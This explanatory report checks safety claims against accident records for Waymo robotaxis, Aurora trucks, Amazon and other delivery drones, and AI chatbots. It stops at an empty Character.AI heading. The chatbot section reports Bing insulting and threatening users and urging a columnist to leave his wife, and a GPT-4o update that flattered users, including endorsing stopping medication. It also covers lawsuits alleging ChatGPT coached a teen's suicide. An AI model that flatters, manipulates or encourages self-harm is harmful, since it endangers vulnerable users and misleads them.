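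Suppose human drivers have 100 police-reportable crashes over some distance, and 30 of them injure someone. A 68% reduction in all crashes leaves 32, and an 81% reduction in injury crashes leaves about six that injure someone. The other 26 damage only property, about 62% fewer than the human drivers' 70. All three percentages are correct, and a company that wants to impress the public will quote the largest.

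One likely reason for the pattern is that a careful driver can avoid some kinds of crash much more easily than others. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. A car that stops properly at a red light can still be hit from behind. Many of Waymo's crashes are also very slight. In 41% of the crashes it reported to NHTSA, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

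In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both results can be true because they cover different years and types of crash, but the gap is wide enough to deserve another outside study. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small.

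Based on this evidence, this report rates the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers as "held up". The rating applies to surface streets in five cities with little snow, not to freeways or deaths.

### Deaths

Human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, at the national rate given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A fleet that averaged three over that distance would have one or none about 20% of the time, so even a very good record could be luck. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crash rates and does not report deaths separately, though it includes them in its count of serious crashes.

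At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco set off a crash that involved a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and that no one was blaming the Waymo.

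In August 2026 an SUV hit a pedestrian in Dallas and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the car had detected him from about 150 feet away and had slowed from 24 to 5 miles per hour when he struck its side. The car stopped immediately. Police said nobody was at fault. The crash began like the Cruise crash of 2023, but this car stayed where it was, and Waymo gave the police and the public details of the car's speed and response.

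A fair comparison with human drivers has to count both deaths, even though Waymo caused neither crash, because the human rate includes drivers who were not at fault. Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but it comes from the company's own simulation. No one can yet test whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

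### The school bus repair

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

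Most of the known cases come from Austin, partly because its school buses could record them. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

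Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a long-standing feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on to clear the road.

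The later software may not be the whole explanation. Atlanta's schools recorded nine illegal passes by Waymos "since May 2025", according to Education Week (2026). If any of them happened that May, the software cannot have caused it.

Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. It wrote to the Austin district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates, and the district complained that five more violations followed, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five violations are weak evidence that the correction failed, since some of the cars may not have received it yet.

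On 20 November, the district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Four days later, NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept operating and relied on the software, although Mawakana had said a few weeks earlier that the company slowed down to deal with safety problems "all the time".

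On 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding. A district official said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving*. Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year for the incident, CBS News reported.

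Later that week Waymo announced a recall and said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer, also cited the company's low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians. That rate is relevant to the overall danger the cars pose to children, but it doesn't measure whether they stop for school buses.

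The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In its 10 December filing, Waymo wrote that it had deployed the update after "successful validation" and that no collisions had occurred. It listed 12 citations linked to the fault, the last on 14 November, so it did not attribute the 1 December pass to that fault.

The violations continued in 2026. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo has cited an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. That finding may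 have been accurate, but it did not rule out a mistake like this one.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, which shows how low the human standard can be. Correcting the software fault could not by itself make the cars obey the law, because the decision to drive on also depended on the remote assistant and on a procedure that let one wrong answer override a correct stop.

The NTSB opened an investigation later in January and has yet to name a probable cause. Peña said Waymo remained confident that it was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*. The company told Reuters that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. Also in January, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries. The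 NTSB and NHTSA are examining that crash separately.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, reached the opposite conclusion from Peña. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counted two failed fixes and gave what he called a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers near school buses requires the number of illegal passes per encounter for both groups. Waymo's safety board considered data on human drivers before it approved the recall, but Waymo has not published its own rate, so the claim cannot be tested.

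On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That does not mean the update made things worse, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair, while NHTSA had almost a year of later reports to draw on. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has kept the total confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot work out whether the monthly number of incidents fell.

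Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is encouraging, because Austin's buses carry cameras and schools there were open for several of those months. But a citation requires someone to record the pass and the police to act on it, and many districts have no cameras.

The assurance that the November update had solved the problem is rated "failed". The rating rests on the documented passes of school buses on 1 December and 12 January, because a recall query is not a finding. Waymo may well have removed the particular software fault it described, but parents and school officials had reason to understand that the cars would now stay stopped for school buses, and the cars did not.

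This failure is compatible with Waymo's good crash record. None of the passes in Austin caused a collision, so they did not raise the company's crash rate, however dangerous they were. They began after a software update, when the fleet had already driven about 100 million miles. Those miles were good evidence about ordinary crashes, but not about how the updated software would respond to a stopped school bus.

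### Aurora's trucks and Baidu's Apollo Go

Aurora, the company that took over Uber's self-driving business, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. It had promised to launch only after completing a safety case for the route, and it had postponed the launch from the end of 2024 because that work was unfinished. The delay gives some reason to take the promise seriously. Within weeks, though, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, while maintaining that the system did not need one.

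By autumn 2025 Aurora had reported about 100,000 driverless miles and no collisions that it attributed to its system. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 30 such collisions per million miles, so it is far too short to support a comparison with human truckers. Aurora waited to launch until it had declared its safety case complete, but outsiders cannot test its assurance because they cannot check whether the case was sound.

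Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, operates on a scale closer to Waymo's. Baidu has said, citing insurance data, that its accident rate is about one-fourteenth of the human rate, a reduction of 93%. That is close to Swiss Re's result for Waymo, but Baidu has not published the insurance claims, mileage and benchmark that an outsider would need to repeat the calculation, so the claim is rated "cannot be tested". In August 2025 an Apollo Go car fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, who escaped unhurt. One accident cannot refute a claim about an average rate.

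## How do delivery drone companies' assurances compare with their accident records?

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but a company needs the FAA's permission to deliver parcels by drone beyond its operator's sight, so its safety assurances usually come with an outside check. Drone accident records are harder to interpret than robotaxi records because drones mostly fly over roofs and gardens and seldom hit anyone when they fail. Amazon's drone unit, Prime Air, has made detailed safety claims and had enough crashes to test several of them. Its competitors Zipline and Wing have made far more deliveries, but there is less public information about their failures.

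### What FAA approval confirms

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, carries parcels of up to five pounds and drops them from about 13 feet. According to Amazon, the test programme ended with 360 hours of FAA certification flights, and the agency approved customer deliveries in October 2024. Because a regulator watched the last stage, this supports Amazon's claim that it tested the drone, but the public cannot learn from it how often the drone fails.

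Approval also applies to a design as it stood at the time. Two MK30s crashed at Amazon's test range two months after the FAA approved the model, and in March 2025 the agency approved changes to how the drone senses altitude. When reporters questioned the design that May, Amazon replied that regulators had reviewed and validated it. That was true, but they had also approved the drone before the crashes.

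### Why "no one was hurt" is weak evidence

A falling drone will probably hit grass, a roof or an empty road, whereas a car that fails in traffic is surrounded by people. A drone company can therefore have many crashes before one injures someone. Suppose that one crash in 1,000 causes an injury. The table shows what would happen to three fleets that each made 100,000 flights.

| Chance of a crash on each flight | Expected crashes | Chance that nobody is hurt |
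|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

All three companies could probably say truthfully that they had never hurt anyone, although the first crashes 100 times as often as the third. Anyone could easily tell them apart by their number of crashes. Their injury records become useful for comparison only after far more flights, or once the drones move to places where more people are outdoors.

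Drones also lack a direct human benchmark, because people have never flown parcels to back gardens in large numbers. The nearest alternative is the van or car trip that the drone replaces. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile car trip kills someone about once in 9 million trips. By the rule of three, a drone company would need about 27.5 million flights without a death to show that its deliveries were no deadlier. It would need even more to match a van that delivers 100 parcels on one round, because the van's risk is spread across all of them.

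### Amazon's early test crashes

Amazon said in April 2022, as it prepared to fly in two new towns, that "no one has ever been injured or harmed" by its test flights. Soper and Day (2022), in *‘Overpromised and underdelivered’*, compared that statement with internal documents, federal records and interviews with 13 current and former employees. They found that Amazon's drones had crashed five times in four months of 2021 at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon.

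In the May crash, a propeller came off. Amazon's staff cleared away the wreckage before telling federal officials, so nobody inspected it, and the FAA advised the company not to disturb crash sites in future. In June, a motor stopped as the drone was changing from vertical climb to forward flight. The automatic landing feature meant for that situation failed, as did a second function meant to stabilise the aircraft. The drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned 25 acres.

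Cheddi Skeete, a former Amazon project manager, said he had objected to a plan to resume testing five days after a motor failure and crash. Colleagues assured him that they had checked roughly 180 motors on some 30 drones, but he doubted they could have done so in that time. Amazon dismissed him in March 2022, and he said it was for raising concerns. Amazon denied this and disputed the number of motors that needed checking. Another former employee, David Johnson, said crews had to do several jobs at once during tests, and two others supported his account. Amazon called it false and said each crew member had one role per flight.

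Amazon said that rigorous testing makes crashes likely and that it learns from them. That is a fair answer, since a company that never crashed a prototype would probably not be testing it hard enough. The failure of two backup functions in one flight is more troubling than the number of crashes, because those functions would protect people once the drones left the test range.

The claim about injuries held up, at least for serious ones. None of the employees' published accounts describes an injury, and a serious injury to a worker or bystander would have been hard to keep out of federal records. But the flights took place on remote land with few people nearby, so the claim is almost no help in predicting how the drone would perform over a suburb.

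Later models also crashed. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 277409*, a user-submitted entry, lists a crash at Pendleton in February 2022. Another test flight there, in November 2023, ended with substantial damage to the drone during landing, according to *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993*.

### What Amazon said about the MK30

Amazon began flying the MK30 for customers in Arizona and Texas in November 2024. In its launch announcement it made these claims:

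- The drone had flown 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 test flights.
- Redundant systems ensured that "no single point of failure can cause loss of control of the drone".
- Its cameras and software could "detect and avoid obstacles", including trampolines and clotheslines that satellite images had missed.
- Amazon had tested it for safe flight in light rain, partly by submerging spinning motors and spraying the drone with water.

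The first claim, about Amazon's testing process, is probably accurate, but outsiders cannot check it because the flight logs aren't public. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. Amazon did not say how many of the 6,300 test flights ended in a crash, and even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 2,100. At that failure rate, about 240,000 of the 500 million drone deliveries Amazon wants to make each year by 2030 would fail.

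### The Oregon crashes of December 2024

On 16 December 2024, about a month after the launch, an MK30 at Pendleton dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to land. At 217 feet it switched off all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story that drew on NTSB documents, attributes the crashes to faulty readings from the drones' lidar, which measures height by bouncing laser light off the ground. The readings caused the software to register that the drones had landed, so it cut the power.

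RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause of one of the crashes as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Rain's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. These crashes therefore cannot be used to test Amazon's claim about light rain. The water tests Amazon described could not have settled it either, because waterproofing a motor does not stop a sensor from misreading raindrops.

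Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a further safeguard. Two metal prongs under the drone, called squat switches, were pushed in when it touched the ground. The software registered a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed, so a single bad lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30, and three people familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes.

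Amazon called the report misleading and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that a different system would have prevented an accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Its spokesperson added that the drone now used several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident.

That last statement is hard to reconcile with the launch claim, because a possibility that Amazon had to eliminate after the crashes must have existed before them. Redundancy protects against a part that breaks by itself, but much less against a mistake in software that every drone runs, which is why two aircraft failed in the same way within minutes. In Amazon's favour, the drones were testing an upgrade on a closed range, where such faults ought to come to light. But Amazon had said that its design ruled out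 loss of control from any single failure, without limiting the claim to one version of the software. The NTSB's finding and Amazon's own account of the repair contradict that claim.

In January 2025 Amazon paused all its drone deliveries. It said the December crashes were not the "primary reason" and that it was responding to dust at its Arizona site, which could cause inaccurate altitude readings in "extremely rare cases". Outsiders cannot test a statement about a company's main motive, but this explanation does not fully separate the pause from the crashes, because dust could cause the same dangerous altitude errors that the faulty update had caused. Amazon kept testing during the pause but did not resume customer deliveries until April, after the FAA had approved its changes.

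### Obstacles, cranes and cables

During the pause, Amazon tested an MK30's response to two hazards at once. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without instructions, began to oscillate and crashed. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes the test. *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), a blog page that reproduces the report, gives the probable cause as the drone's failure "to maintain clearance from an obstacle". The operator reported no mechanical fault.

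The next collisions happened during customer deliveries. On 1 October 2025 an MK30 in Tolleson, Arizona, flew into the boom of a construction crane. The crane's operator stopped work to inspect the damage, and a second MK30 hit the same boom nine minutes after the first. Both drones were wrecked and a battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

Amazon's procedure required ground crews to scan the skyline twice a day, in the morning and around midday. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that copies the board's records, the crew finished its morning scan at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstruction, and workers put up a crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The crane stood close to a route that the drones flew at about 200 feet, and the next scan was hours away.

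The second drone set off at 9:56, seven minutes after the first one stopped sending data, according to *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025). The record does not show when Amazon's staff noticed the loss. A rule against launching any drone while another was unaccounted for would have prevented the second collision.

The next day, Amazon said it had completed an internal review and was confident that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reported. It added visual inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions, and planned to resume flights the day after that. Within two months it had launched in several more places, including Waco, Texas, and a suburb of Detroit. The assurance cannot be tested yet, because the NTSB's records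 on the crane are marked as factual reports and give no probable cause. It could be narrowly true if Amazon never designed the MK30 to detect cranes while cruising. In that case nothing malfunctioned, and the weakness was relying on two scans a day. But customers who had read the launch announcement would not have expected two drones in a row to hit a stationary crane.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem". The association has an interest in strict rules because its members share low airspace with drones. But the timing of the two flights supports its point.

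Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have struck thin cables twice. On 18 November 2025, one clipped an internet cable in Waco while climbing away from a delivery. Its "safe contingent landing" feature, which looks for a clear spot and brings the drone down, appears to have worked. Amazon itself reported the incident and paid for the repair. On 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable and lost a propeller while leaving a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan. It came down on a neighbour's roof, tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Amazon said there were no injuries, and the FAA is investigating.

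Between those two incidents, in February 2026, an MK30 crashed at an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. A resident filming it said it moved slowly towards the building before pieces fell. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026) reported that the fire department found minimal damage, and that Amazon apologised and said it was looking for the cause.

The NTSB found that an MK30 had not kept clear of an obstacle, which contradicted Amazon's general claim that the drone could detect and avoid them. The test was hard, but a drone can also face two hazards at once in a suburb. Amazon's more specific claim about clotheslines cannot be tested, because it concerned the descent to a delivery, while both cable strikes happened on the way up, and Amazon has not published how often the system detects thin lines. As far as anyone can tell, that claim was accurate, but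 it did not cover the ascent after a delivery.

These incidents involved five drones in about 14 months of customer service. They are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because Amazon had published no delivery total since it passed 100 in 2023, as FLYING noted after the Waco incident. Five collisions would be one in 2,000 if there had been 10,000 flights, an alarming rate over houses, but one in 200,000 if there had been a million. Official records of the incidents may also be incomplete. The NTSB classed the Waco strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, so the public learned of it from a video that CNBC obtained.

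*Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a consultant's study for one of Amazon's expansions, described the drone in a footnote as "independently safe" a month before the crane collisions. The study is on the FAA's website, but that does not make the description an FAA finding. Taken as Amazon's own position, it is an absolute claim that cannot be tested.

### Matternet's parachute

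Swiss Post and Matternet, a Californian drone maker, began flying laboratory samples between Swiss hospitals in 2017. They said that if a drone got into trouble, a parachute would open and lower it gently. In January 2019 a drone had a navigation fault over Zurich, and its parachute brought it down in the lake. In May, after flights had resumed, another drone failed over the city. Its parachute opened, but the line connecting it to the drone broke, and the drone fell into woodland not far from a group of small children. Nobody was hurt.

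Swiss accident investigators confirmed that the parachute line had broken. Swiss Post grounded the drones and announced that the parachute would have two metal-reinforced lines instead of one.

The assurance about the parachute proved wrong, since the parachute worked in only one of these two emergencies. Thousands of uneventful deliveries would not have been evidence for it, because a parachute does nothing on a normal flight. Its reliability has to be judged by how often it works in emergencies.

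### Zipline and Wing

Zipline started by delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda and now also serves American shoppers. Alphabet owns both Wing and Waymo. According to FLYING, Zipline and Wing had together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide by November 2025.

Zipline has advertised more than 100 million miles of autonomous flight without a serious injury. A serious injury to a bystander would probably have made the news, at least in the United States, so the claim is plausible. But the company operates in several countries with different reporting rules, and no public register covers them all, so the claim cannot be tested.

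Even if none of the two companies' 2 million deliveries had killed anyone, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1.5 deaths per million deliveries, about 14 times the figure for a ten-mile car trip. The true rate is probably much lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from engineering details, such as the aircraft's weight, rather than from the accident record. A former Amazon engineer told Soper and Day that Wing's drone weighed about 11 pounds, compared with 85 for the model Amazon was testing at the time.

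Wing made a bolder claim in April 2019, when it became the first drone company the FAA certified as an air carrier. It said its data showed that a delivery by Wing posed less risk to pedestrians than the same trip by car. Wing had made about 70,000 test flights, which even with no injuries could rule out only a rate above one injury in about 23,000 flights. That was too few flights to support the claim on their own, so it must have depended on calculations about what a light drone would do if it fell. Wing did not publish enough of these calculations for outsiders to test the claim.

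In September 2022, a Wing drone came down on power lines near Brisbane, Australia, and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. Nobody was hurt, so the crash would not appear in any count of injuries.

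## What did AI company leaders say about chatbot safety, and what followed?

When AI developers discuss chatbot safety, they usually describe their pre-release testing or say they have brought a known problem under control, rather than calling the chatbot "safe" outright. These claims are hard to check because most conversations are private and the developer holds nearly all the data.

### Microsoft's Bing, February 2023

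Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, to a first group of users on 7 February 2023. It said it had worked with OpenAI on safeguards against harmful content, and its staff described tests in which software simulated conversations with malicious users.

Within days of the launch, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. During a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft replied that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

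Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is hard to accept, because any tester can hold a long conversation. A user in India had also complained on Microsoft's support forum the previous November about a rude chatbot the company was testing there.

Microsoft's assurance about its safeguards cannot be tested, because the company named no outcome they would prevent and no regulator examined them. Shortening conversations did curb the strangest replies, which suggests that Microsoft diagnosed the problem correctly, but only after the launch.

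### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The company said it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model had scored no higher than "Medium" risk on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion or autonomous action. A week later OpenAI added that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks.

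That July, the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into a single week to meet the launch date. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had rehearsed them. He said executives had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. He conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

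According to both accounts, OpenAI ran the tests before the launch, so that part of the assurance held up. Even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. Outsiders cannot check whether the tests were thorough enough to justify the "Medium" rating. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, published in August, mentions more than 100 outside testers. They worked from early March to late June, so some of their work came too late to support a statement made in May.

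### The flattering update

The problems GPT-4o later caused differed from the catastrophes in the framework. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to the model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon found that the updated model praised almost anything. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples, including replies that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million at the time.

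OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

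The company's tests missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had given the update to a small group of users and measured whether they liked it, and they did. A flattering model will do well on any such measure, so the trial favoured the fault that OpenAI needed to catch. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none measured sycophancy, the technical term for this flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

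Nine days before the rollout, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework containing the sentence "we build for safety at every step". The phrase is loose, but by the company's own admission the assurance failed. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy in its models, and its staff had discussed the risk, but it had no test for sycophancy when it released the update. OpenAI reversed the update within days, and few companies have described their own mistakes so openly.

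OpenAI also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the measurements looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. OpenAI had not made enough public by then for anyone to test that promise.

### "Mitigate the serious mental health issues"

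During 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious with people in distress. The chatbot prompted users to take breaks in long conversations and gave less direct advice on difficult personal matters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower models that follow safety rules more reliably.

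On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He mentioned "new tools" but gave no figures. In the same post, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he promised a version with more of GPT-4o's personality within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December. OpenAI missed the December date.

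OpenAI published the figures 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column below multiplies OpenAI's percentages by the 800 million weekly users Altman had cited that month.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate users per week | Fall in poor responses in real use | Pass rate on hard test cases, before and after |
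|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 50% to 97% |

If "mitigate" means "reduce", these measurements support Altman's claim. The updated model seems to date from 3 October, so he may well have seen similar results before he posted. But a 65% fall leaves 35% of the poor responses, and OpenAI did not publish how common they had been. If the older model had responded badly to one in ten of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning, the number affected would fall from 120,000 people a week to 42,000; at one in 1,000, it would fall from 1,200 to 420.

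OpenAI warns that the 9% failure rate on the suicide test does not represent ordinary use, because it chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers.

OpenAI also defined what counted as a good response, and its own software did much of the scoring. The outside clinicians it recruited found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than its immediate predecessor. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of the responses.

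Steven Adler, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wrote that he had "major questions" about whether the company had fixed the problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*. OpenAI's later posts describe unfinished work. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no failure rates for the period since Altman's post. In May, OpenAI described recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

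Altman's statement belongs under "cannot be tested" because he didn't say what level of risk would make it safe to relax the restrictions, and nobody outside the company has checked the measurements. The published evidence suggests real progress on a problem that still affected many people.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context, and that the company's response includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. In that response, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

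Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation, according to Ortutay (2025) in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help*, is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing them. The four deaths came before Altman's October statement, so the suits do not show whether the fixes he described worked, even if every allegation is true.

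On 14 October 2026, a year to the day after his post, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They also cite recent incidents involving OpenAI's autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

A California court has combined many of the private cases into one proceeding. The claims are so far only allegations, and OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in that proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) describes the families as still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

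### Why causation and exposure are harder to establish than for cars

The NTSB could reconstruct the Uber crash in Tempe from the car's data, and nobody doubted that the impact had killed Elaine Herzberg. The cause is harder to establish when someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The person made decisions along the way, and may have been ill, isolated or in crisis before the first message. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, so investigators would expect to find heavy use before a death even if the chatbot had made no difference. They can simulate a crash with a different car, but they can't simulate how the person's year would have gone without the chatbot.

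Counting deaths also cannot show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. Raising or lowering the risk by 1% would change that total by 720 deaths, which would be too few to notice. A dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with a chatbot that causes many deaths or one that prevents more than it causes.

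Transcripts can still be strong evidence in a single case. If a chatbot encouraged someone to die, that is a serious failure whether or not the encouragement was decisive. But the public usually sees only the excerpts one side chose to quote.

Exposure is just as hard to measure, even after a developer has decided whether to count messages, conversations or users. To learn how often its model mishandles suicidal users, the developer must first identify them, and its detector makes mistakes. Suppose that 15 in 10,000 users are planning suicide, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. For every 10,000 users, it will flag about 13.5 correctly and 10 wrongly, giving a measured rate of 0.235% when the true rate is 0.15%. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the measured rate falls by about a fifth, to 0.185%, although nothing has changed for any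 user. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in method can have a large effect on its numbers and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

The developer also can't see what happens after the user closes the app, so its data can show that the model answered well, but not that the user was all right.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

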